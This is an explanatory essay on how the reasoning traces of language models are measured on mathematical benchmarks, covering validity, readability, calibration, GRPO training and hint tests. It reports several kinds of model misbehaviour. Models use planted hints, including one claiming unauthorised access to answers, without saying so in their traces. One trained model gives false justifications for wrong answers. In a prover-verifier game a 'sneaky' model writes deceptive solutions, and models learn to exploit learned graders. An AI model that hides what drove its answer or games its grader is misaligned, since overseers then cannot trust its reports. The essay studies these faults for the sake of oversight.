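# Measuring faithfulness and reliability of reasoning models on mathematical benchmarks

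## What is measured, and on which benchmarks?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of steps, called its trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. A trace may take a few lines on a school sum and many pages on a contest problem, with false starts, checks and changes of plan. The best-known open example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the mathematical examples in the fine-tuning data average about 6,100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

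A model can give a right answer after writing wrong steps, and even flawless steps can have little to do with how it got the answer. This makes it risky to read a trace as an explanation of the answer, but many people do. Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treat the chain as a way of interpreting the model.

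### Five properties that can come apart

Suppose a model has to work out the cost of 12 pens sold at 3 for £2. The answer is £8. Here are three ways the model might reach it.

- *The clean trace.* "12 pens make 4 groups of 3. Each group costs 2 pounds. 4 × 2 = 8."
- *The trace with two slips.* "One pen costs 2 ÷ 3 = 0.75 pounds. 12 × 0.75 = 8." Both sums are wrong: 2 ÷ 3 is about 0.67, and 12 × 0.75 is 9. The first slip adds a pound to the total and the second takes it off again.
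- *The trace with a silent hint.* This time the prompt also contains the line "My teacher says it's 8 pounds." Without that line the model answers 18 pounds, because it turns the price upside down and charges 1.50 a pen. With the line it answers 8, writes out the same four-groups derivation as in the clean trace, and never mentions the teacher.

*Answer correctness* is whether the final answer matches the reference answer. Equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, count as matching. All three pass this check.

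*Validity* is whether the steps form a correct derivation of the answer, regardless of what computation the model performed. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, count reasoning as correct if and only if each step follows logically from the problem statement and the steps before it. By this criterion, the trace with two slips fails, while the one with the silent hint passes because its mathematics is correct.

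*Faithfulness* is agreement between the account in the trace and what actually produced the answer. The trace with the silent hint is unfaithful because the teacher's line fixed the answer and the trace leaves it out. Reading the trace cannot reveal this, since its text is identical to that of the clean trace. One has to run the model with and without the line and compare the results, as in the hint test. The faithfulness of the trace with two slips is unknown. The model may have gone through 0.75, in which case the trace faithfully records bad arithmetic, or it may have reached 8 by a route it never wrote down. Barez and colleagues describe a case of the second kind, in which a model writes that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without comment.

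Papers define faithfulness differently, which can cause confusion. Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if it is sound, causally relevant to the answer and complete, so by their definition the trace with two slips is unfaithful regardless of what happened inside the model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats faithfulness and validity as separate targets. Separating them seems better for measurement, because a mathematician can judge validity by reading the trace, while testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model.

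*Readability* is how easily a person can follow the trace, whether or not it is correct. Studies often call a readable trace "interpretable". The trace with two slips is about as readable as the clean one. A correct derivation that switches between English and Chinese mid-sentence is hard to read.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Unlike the other properties, it applies to a set of answers rather than a single one. A well-calibrated model that states 90% confidence on each of 200 problems should get about 180 right. Researchers summarise calibration with scores such as expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

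### What the training rewards

Reasoning models get their habits from two kinds of training, and in their usual form both depend on the final answer.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example traces. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem from an earlier version of the model and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 reasoning examples. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For most of the mathematics, "correct" meant that the final answer matched, so a trace like the one with two slips could be kept.

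In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program checks them, and an update to the model makes the successful attempts more probable. The most common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ outputs. Each output $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, which in the simplest case is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each output:

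$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. (The full objective also limits how far a single update can move the model, and penalises drift from a reference version of it.)

In a group of four outputs for the pens problem, the clean trace and the trace with two slips both end in 8, a third output ends in 18, and the fourth groups the pens correctly but then writes 4 × 2 = 6. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the outcome-based version of GRPO, every token in an output receives the same advantage. The update therefore strengthens "2 ÷ 3 = 0.75" as much as "12 pens make 4 groups of 3", and it weakens that same correct grouping step in the fourth output. *VeriGate* (2026)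 identifies the lack of an explicit mechanism for crediting individual steps as GRPO's central weakness.

Rewarding the final answer puts indirect pressure on the reasoning steps. Bad steps usually lead to bad answers, so training on many thousands of problems tends to discourage them. This pressure disappears when a bad step doesn't make the answer wrong. It also disappears when all the outputs in a group fail, because equal rewards leave nothing to compare; DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, drops such questions. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews several GRPO variants that change the normalisation, the clipping or the choice of questions, and finds that they still rely mainly on the reward for the final outcome.

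DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the precursor of DeepSeek-R1, with GRPO alone, on 16 outputs per question. It used only two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for placing the reasoning between the right pair of tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME (described below) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. This reward covered one narrow aspect of readability, and DeepSeek added no separate reward for validity or faithfulness.

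Another option is to reward the reasoning steps instead of the final answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) hired people to label 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and trained a second model to predict the labels. When that model picked the best of many sampled solutions, its pick was right on 78.2% of test problems, clearly better than with a model trained only on final answers. They did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. DeepSeek decided against learned graders for its reasoning tasks, whether they scored answers or steps, because the model finds ways to exploit them in long training runs. A rule that compares two numbers is crude but harder to exploit. Rewarding steps in training therefore depends on whether anyone has a step grader that stays reliable when a model is optimised against it.

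### The benchmarks, roughly in order of difficulty

The pens question resembles those in GSM8K, the easiest of the standard sets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set, which contains 8,500 grade-school word problems written by paid workers. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. The test portion has 1,319 questions, and the answers are whole numbers.

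MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collects 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. The answer, which may be a number or a formula, goes in a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) got 18 out of 20 problems right in an hour, without a calculator. Most recent papers use MATH-500, the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues kept for evaluation when they moved the other 4,500 into their training set to get more data. DeepSeek-R1 scores 97.3% on it.

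Some benchmarks take their problems from American high-school contests. The first contests in the series, the AMC 10 and AMC 12, are multiple-choice, but benchmark versions usually remove the choices and ask for the number. One common set, AMC23, has 40 problems. Strong performers go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets two versions of the AIME a year, each with 15 questions whose answers are integers from 0 to 999. The questions get harder through the exam, and the first few are at about AMC 12 level, according to Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*. A full year of AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

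HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, is somewhat harder still. Its answers are short but need not be integers, and test sets typically use 30 problems from one February round. Omni-MATH is much larger, with 4,428 olympiad-type problems from many countries. Their answers take so many forms that a language model, called a judge model, often has to grade them.

Proof contests have no final answer to match. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the next level of the American competitions, has six proof questions over two days and nine hours. A grader has to read each proof and decide whether it works, so the score measures validity directly. This makes these contests very informative, but grading is slow and expensive, and six problems is a tiny sample.

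FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, returns to checkable answers but with much harder problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model may run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a small Python function. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 338 current problems, twelve of them public, with 295 in the lower tiers and 43 in Tier 4. It also describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting most of them and deleting twelve. Expert vetting had missed these errors, and scores from before and after the update are not comparable. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

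GPQA-Diamond often appears in the same results tables, but it tests science rather than mathematics. Its 198 multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. Random guessing gets a quarter of them right, compared with about one in a thousand on the AIME.

The usual score on all the sets with checkable answers is pass@1, the expected share of problems that a model solves with one sampled answer each. Because sampling is random, a careful evaluator draws $k$ answers to each problem and averages:

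$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The benchmark score is the mean of this over all problems. DeepSeek used $k = 64$ for the AIME and 16 for MATH-500. Pass@1 is not the same as a majority vote, in which the model's most frequent answer counts as its only one. Voting lifted DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7% on the 2024 AIME, so it matters which of the two a paper reports.

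### Why mathematics, and what the answer check misses

The main attraction of mathematical benchmarks is that a program can grade answers, such as those to AIME problems, without a person reading them, which is hardly true of essays or legal advice. The grading rules can be very simple. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) take the number after GSM8K's standard answer marker, or the last number in the response if the marker is missing, and accept it if it is within 0.001 of the reference. They count a response with no recognisable answer as wrong. Formulas are harder to grade. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that different extraction rules changed accuracy on MATH by up to 5%.

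Mathematics also has difficulty labels that long predate language models. Contest organisers order their problems by difficulty, and benchmarks range from GSM8K to the much harder FrontierMath, so researchers can test whether a finding about traces holds on both easy and hard problems. When top models saturate one benchmark, researchers can move to a harder one. Contests also produce new problems every year, which helps limit contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data.

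Checking only the final answer does not test the reasoning that leads to it. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answers in 2021 and warned that some of those marked correct would contain flawed reasoning. Guo and colleagues later measured how often this happens on olympiad-type problems. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solve 146 problems with checkable answers, and asked mathematics graduate students with contest experience to examine the reasoning, with three rounds of review. The final answer was right on 117 problems, but the reasoning was sound on only 58 of those, just under half. On the IMO problems, the models got 13 answers right, none with sound reasoning.

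Those figures come from two models from early 2025 and shouldn't be generalised to all reasoning models. The grading was also strict, in that generalising from a pattern in small cases without proof counted as an error. The AIME checks only the final answer, so a student or a model that guesses correctly this way still gets the point.

A simple automatic check may not be enough to measure the quality of reasoning steps. Şenol and colleagues used a classifier to look for contradictions between neighbouring sentences in the traces of seven models on four benchmarks. They found no significant correlation between this measure of coherence and accuracy. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because there are only 28 data points and the classifier can miss any error that doesn't contradict a neighbouring sentence. But it does suggest that one cannot infer the quality of the steps from the score.

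### Which models researchers can study

Researchers need access to a model's reasoning traces to measure anything about them. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and read its full traces. The company also released six smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning existing open models on the same set of about 800,000 examples. The smallest run on a single graphics card. A researcher can stop one mid-trace, change a line, let it continue and see whether the answer changes.

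Many closed models allow none of this. OpenAI has shown users a summary instead of the raw trace since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. A summary may be tidier than the trace and may omit the step that mattered, so a test of its readability or faithfulness only measures the summary. This is why so much of the evidence comes from small open models, which are weaker than the systems most people use. Outsiders mostly can't check whether the small models' traces behave like those of the strongest closed models.

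Even a raw trace is partly a product of design. Before the main training of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite traces from DeepSeek-R1-Zero in a more natural, conversational style, then had a language model rewrite more traces the same way. As a result, DeepSeek-R1 tends to write "I", whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company acknowledges that this style may earn unwarranted trust from users and attributes the vividness of the traces mainly to its own engineering.

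## Can a reader follow the trace?

Rewriting traces, as DeepSeek did, makes them more "interpretable" in the sense that their text is easier to read. Interpretability is also the name of a separate field, in which researchers study a model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) to work out what it computes.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, similarly distinguish explanations from legible solutions, and a model can give either without the other. An explanation describes how the model reasoned, accurately or not, while a legible solution lets a reader check whether it is correct, however the model found it.

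### Why traces become hard to read

Rewarding only the answer leaves the wording of the trace free. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this formally. They treat a model $\pi$ as a probability distribution over traces and answers for each prompt $x$, and define its language drift as its average distance from a distribution $P$ of human language:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

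The KL divergence inside the brackets is zero when the model's distribution matches that of human text, and it grows as human text becomes less probable under the model. Any string of tokens that leads to the right answer earns as much reward as plain English. Drift provably has no upper limit under this kind of reinforcement learning, but it stays bounded when a model imitates a fixed set of traces. One example is a small Llama model trained on GSM8K, which confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

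Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that keeping traces readable may reduce performance. But their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the trace, so a model counts as having drifted if it becomes surer of the right answer than human writers are, even if it still writes clear English. They acknowledge this, and also that their proofs don't show how much drift training needs in practice.

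### Automatic checks

The easiest measurements to run don't need a reader. A program can check whether a trace has headed sections and numbered steps, and whether a cross-reference such as "by step 2" points to a step that exists. These checks measure organisation. A model could pass them by labelling the steps of a confused argument, because the program doesn't test whether step 2 supports the claim.

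The plausibility score in *Catch Me If You Can* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2025) checks only surface features. An explanation earns points for reaching 10 tokens, for reaching 20, for containing two markers such as "first" and "second", for reusing two keywords from the question, and for having neighbouring sentences that share enough words. Twenty tokens of nonsense could earn all of these points. Checks for contradictions between sentences are slightly more demanding, but Şenol and colleagues cite work in which their correlation with human judgements was at most 0.453.

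In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared surface measures of traces with a test of whether another model could use them. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on MATH, GPQA and law-school logic puzzles. For each trace they measured its length, the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one, and the number of times the model backtracks. A trace that gave only the answer would score very well on these measures, so they also gave increasingly long openings of each trace to a small model, either Phi-3-Mini or Llama-3.2-1B, and checked whether it could finish the problem. The trace's *transfer utility* is the small model's average accuracy across these openings.

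The models ranked differently on the two kinds of measure. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models and the least repetition, but came eleventh for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first for transfer utility, despite ranking tenth for length and eleventh for repetition. Some of what looks like padding evidently helps a weaker reader.

It may help with checking too. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to judge whether traces were right or wrong. On MATH, the higher a model's transfer utility, the more often a trace flagged as wrong really was wrong. The rank correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for natural ones. On GPQA, the relation disappeared once they controlled for length, perhaps because a small model can re-derive algebra but not facts about chemistry. All the readers were language models, so we don't know whether people would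 benefit in the same way.

### Judge models

A judge model can stand in for a reader more directly. In pairwise judging it sees two traces for the same problem and picks the one that is easier to follow. The score is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model's traces win. A careful evaluator shows each pair in both orders, in case the judge favours whichever comes first. (ReFIne, a method that trains models to write traces in tagged sections, has faced three kinds of judge.)

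A win rate is relative, so a trace that beats an unreadable one 90% of the time may still be hard to read. It also reflects the judge's preferences, which may be for headings, a confident tone or a neat summary at the end. Some indirect evidence comes from reward models, which learn from pairwise preferences to score responses. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, Roytburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between reward-model scores and transfer utility (between −0.09 and +0.02). Those reward models learned general preferences and were not instructed to assess readability, so a judge with that instruction might do better.

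The alternative is to score each trace on a fixed scale. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt for a judge model to give two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning unaided, in the language of the question. Completeness, called coverage in most of the paper, measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. For example, if the problem is to find the hypotenuse of a triangle with legs 3 and 4, the solution "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for completeness.

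They tested the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by deliberately damaging good traces. Encoding the text or swapping in nonsense words cut legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and deleting steps lowered completeness. They then scored five models on four hard benchmarks, of which only the AIME was purely mathematical, and pooled the results. Legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and completeness from 95.3% to 99.4%. Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge.

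These scores are weak evidence of how easily a reader would catch a mistake. Emmons and colleagues scored only traces with right answers, because they wanted to know whether successful reasoning is visible, and this excludes the traces that most need checking. The rubric is also designed to ignore errors. In one example from the judge's prompt, the trace correctly derives a hypotenuse of 5, then rejects it and uses a nonexistent "Newton's law of triangles" to get 2.92. The final answer is 5, and the trace gets full marks on both scales. Emmons and colleagues advise against using the scores as a training target, since a model could learn to write whatever the judge scores highly.

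The rubric can still be used to detect a change within one model. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) applies it with another judge, GPT-OSS 20B, on four sets of logic and general reasoning problems. Training for correct answers alone lowered legibility by 2.1 points, while training for faithfulness alone raised it by 1.5. The directions of these changes fit Sullivan and Koller's argument, but the changes are small and none of the four sets is a mathematical benchmark.

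### Asking people what they think

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compares people's ratings of reasoning traces with how useful the traces are for training. The traces answer questions about events that overlap in time, not mathematical problems. The study used four kinds of trace: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of these by GPT-4o-mini, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, and correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. The last kind came from a companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025).

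Each kind went to 25 people, who saw five examples and gave ratings out of 5:

| | Raw R1 | Summary | Later explanation | Program-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The order was nearly the reverse for training. Fine-tuning on the raw R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of four small models, and the program-built traces were among the worst. So a trace can be useful for training without being easy to read. The study can't show that readability itself hurts training, because the four kinds of trace also differ in length and in how much reasoning they contain.

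DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 99.2% for legibility with Emmons and colleagues' main judge, but came last with these raters. The two evaluations used different tasks and different criteria. The judge's rubric does not penalise length or dead ends, both of which people find tiring. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants diagnosing errors in traces complained of excessive length and repetition, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself midway.

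One weakness of ratings is that a person can feel they followed a trace and still miss an error in it. Bhambri and colleagues did not test for this.

### Timing people and counting their mistakes

A stricter test gives people a mix of right and wrong solutions and a time limit, then scores how accurately they judge which are right. Pleasant prose improves a model's result on this test only if it helps readers tell right solutions from wrong ones.

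Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested this in 2024 on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They first trained a GPT-4-family model with a reward for correct answers only. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human checkers became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably.

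Their remedy was a game between two models. A *prover* writes solutions and a much smaller *verifier*, with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute in the main run, scores how likely they are to be correct. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions from earlier provers, and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover trains against that verifier in one of two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role incorrect ones that do.

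Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for its batch. The prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

An unconvincing solution therefore loses, whether or not its answer is correct. In the sneaky role, the prover makes increasingly subtle mistakes, which the verifier learns to catch. A verifier that is harder to fool then pushes the helpful prover towards solutions that are easy to recognize as correct.

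For the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as those from before training, and it solved substantially more problems than before. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap the paper calls a "legibility tax".

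Surprisingly, training against a small model helped people even though no human judgement entered the reward. But the problems were easy, and the solutions were far shorter than a modern reasoning trace. The game also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The paper also defines a correct solution by its final answer, so it does not test validity, and a contractor who rejected the pens trace with two slips would presumably have counted as mistaken.

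### Does readability help oversight?

The argument for readable traces is that a person or a monitoring program can only act on what it understands. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats readability as one of several conditions for monitoring. The model must need its trace for hard reasoning, the trace must be readable and faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour in it, and reading it must add something to watching the model's actions. If the trace is gibberish, the last two conditions fail even if it is faithful. Unreadable traces are already a practical problem. OpenAI's report on a recent case of misbehaving agents prints plain-language versions next to the agents' original traces.

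Davies and Bearman want developers to publish an average score on the 0-to-4 legibility scale, assigned by a judge calibrated against human ratings. Google DeepMind reports something close to this, but Anthropic and OpenAI define and measure legibility differently, so readers can't yet rank the companies on legibility.

The objection is that clear writing makes a false account more convincing. Bhambri and colleagues' ratings give it some support. People rated the later explanations well above the raw traces on every question about understanding, including whether the text helped them see why the model reached its conclusion. But GPT-4o-mini wrote those explanations after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they can't be a record of how R1 reached its answer, and readers had no way to tell this from the text.

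In a pilot by Kirchner and colleagues, people's accuracy fell from round to round when they were shown the sneaky prover's deliberately deceptive solutions. The pilot had only 10 contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. In the same pilot, people's accuracy did not change significantly with a prover trained only to convince the verifier, with no reward for being right.

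I think the objection is right about faithfulness and weaker for validity. When a derivation is clear, a reader at least has a chance of finding a false step, and in the main experiment people judged solutions more accurately when they were clearer. But even a perfectly clear solution would not reveal the teacher's hint in the pens example. The same difference matters for a remedy that Kirchner and colleagues suggest for the legibility tax, which is to let one model reason in any form and train a second to turn the result into a proof that people can check. This could work well for mathematics, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, but it would defeat the purpose of oversight, because the reader would see only the second model's account.

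## Does the trace admit what changed the answer?

Reading the trace can't reveal the unmentioned hint in the pens example, so researchers use an experiment called the hint test to detect such influences. A researcher adds an influence to the prompt, checks that it changed the answer, and then checks whether the trace mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before the first reasoning models came out. Most current work follows the version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study.

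### The test, step by step

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, $a_0$.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to an answer $h$, and record the new answer, $a_h$, and its trace.
3. Keep the case only if the answer moved to the hint, so that $a_0 \neq h$ and $a_h = h$.
4. Count how many of the remaining traces acknowledge the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share found in step 4. Written as a conditional probability, it is

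$$D = P(\text{trace acknowledges the hint} \mid a_0 \neq h,\ a_h = h)$$

The pens example passes step 3 because the teacher's line changed the answer from 18 to 8. Its trace doesn't mention that line, so the example lowers the disclosure rate. If a model ignores every hint, no examples pass step 3 and the rate is undefined.

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. The prompt might cite a Stanford professor's opinion, attribute an earlier answer to the model, mark one option with a visual pattern, include an answer key in fake metadata, show the code of an automatic grader, or tell the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the answer. Some hints were right and others wrong.

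Some answers move to the hint by accident, because a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. Chen and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rate by a factor $\alpha$ and capping the result at 1. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, write the corrected rate as

$$D_{\text{corrected}} = \min\left\{\frac{D}{\alpha},\ 1\right\}$$

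Here $\alpha$ estimates the share of the switches that the hint really caused. The estimate assumes that accidental switches spread evenly over the options. Suppose a question has $n$ options, a share $p$ of answers moves to the hint, and a share $q$ moves to one of the $n-2$ options that are neither the original answer nor the hint. Accidents should then bring $q/(n-2)$ of the answers to the hint, which gives

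$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

If 30 of 100 answers to four-option questions switch to the hinted option and 4 switch to the other two options, about 2 of the 30 switches are accidental. Then $\alpha$ is 28/30, or 0.93, and dividing a raw rate of 0.25 by $\alpha$ gives 0.27. The division also assumes that no accidental switch comes with an acknowledgement.

### Low rates in two reasoning models

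Chen and colleagues took their questions from GPQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. Anthropic reports that, averaged over the kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the more worrying hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left the hint out were on average substantially longer than traces that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

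The researchers suspected that the questions were too easy, since a model that can answer without its trace may well leave out of the trace whatever decided the answer. They therefore trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only right answers, and expected it to rely on its traces more and disclose more. The disclosure rate rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one set of test questions and by 41% on the other, but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA despite much more training. The hard mathematics problems were used only for training, and the disclosure rates all come from multiple-choice questions, most of them on other subjects.

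Another experiment rewarded a model for choosing a hinted answer that was wrong. The model learned to do so on over 99% of prompts, but in most of the setups it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its traces. In many traces, it instead gave a false justification for the wrong answer.

### When the hint is right

Step 3 requires the first answer to differ from the hint, so whenever the hint is correct, the first answer was wrong. But a model that fails a question once may solve it on the next attempt without help. The test then counts the trace as unfaithful for omitting the hint, even though the model derived the answer and did not use the hint.

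Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, then sees each one again with the right answer as a hint and gets 50 right. In 27 of those 50 traces, the model mentions the hint. In another 20, it solves the problem without using the hint and doesn't mention it. In the last 3, it uses the hint without mentioning it. The measured disclosure rate is 27/50, or 0.54. Excluding the 20 problems solved without the hint, it is 27/30, or 0.90.

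Chen and colleagues' correction barely helps here. It estimates the number of accidental switches to the hinted option from switches to other options, but a model that re-solves a problem reaches the right option, which is also the hinted one. If 4 of the 100 answers had switched to the remaining wrong options, $\alpha$ would be 48/50 and the corrected rate only 0.56.

In an informal 2026 replication, an automated system ran experiments, mostly designed by people, on thirty models, ten of them from the Claude family. All thirty disclosed the hint they followed more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The researchers then sampled five answers without a hint to each question a model had got wrong, and dropped the questions it got right at least once, about 41% of them. All thirty models still showed a gap, but the median fell to 19 points.

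Even a 19-point gap may be too high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on about 15% of new attempts at questions it had first got wrong. A question with that success rate has a 44% chance of producing five failures in a row, so some re-solved problems probably got through the filter. The grading may also add to the gap. When a hint is right, good reasoning leads to the same answer, and a judge model can easily conclude that the reasoning didn't depend on the hint mentioned in the trace. Counting every mention, whether or not the reasoning relied on it, gave a gap of 21 points before any questions were dropped. The correct-hint figures are also noisy because strong models get few questions wrong. Most models supplied between 14 and 63 such questions from MMLU.

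There is also separate evidence that re-solving is only part of the explanation. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases and helpful hints in fewer than 2%. It also rechecked its answers significantly less often when given a helpful hint, so the helpful hints changed the traces even though the traces hardly ever mentioned them.

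Using only wrong hints avoids the re-solving problem, but models follow wrong hints less often, so fewer cases remain after step 3. In system cards for several of its 2025 models, Anthropic wrote that its newer models misbehaved too rarely on such tests for the results to mean much. The replication found that every Claude model tested still followed some wrong hints, although the newer ones did so less than the models in the original study.

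### Mention and dependence

Counting acknowledgements is as hard as collecting the cases. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three graders to the same 10,276 traces, all from cases where one of 12 open models had switched to a wrong hinted answer on MMLU or GPQA.

- A list of 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", marked 74.4% of the traces as faithful.
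- The same list followed by a panel of three judge models, which voted on every trace that matched no pattern, marked 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, working alone as the judge, marked 69.7%.

(The word-pattern figure needs some caution. The paper's results by model agree with 74.4%, but its results by kind of hint imply about 82%.)

These graders differ mainly in what they accept as an acknowledgement. The word patterns accept any *mention* of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepts only *dependence*, where the trace presents the hint as a reason for its answer. Young gives the example of a trace that reports the professor's suggestion of B, announces a careful analysis of the chemistry, and concludes that it also arrives at B. The word patterns accept this trace, but Claude Sonnet 4 rejects it because the trace presents the professor only as agreeing with its answer.

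The choice matters far more for some hints than for others:

| Kind of hint | Patterns, then panel (% faithful) | Claude Sonnet 4 (% faithful) |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Metadata with an answer key | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| Answer expected by the grader | 80.6 | 77.7 |

For the professor's opinion, the panel method alone accepted 883 traces, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone accepted 2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06 for this hint. The highest kappa was only 0.42, for the grader hints. For metadata, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted more traces than the panel method did. It counted vague phrases such as "expected format" as references to the answer key, and no word pattern matched them.

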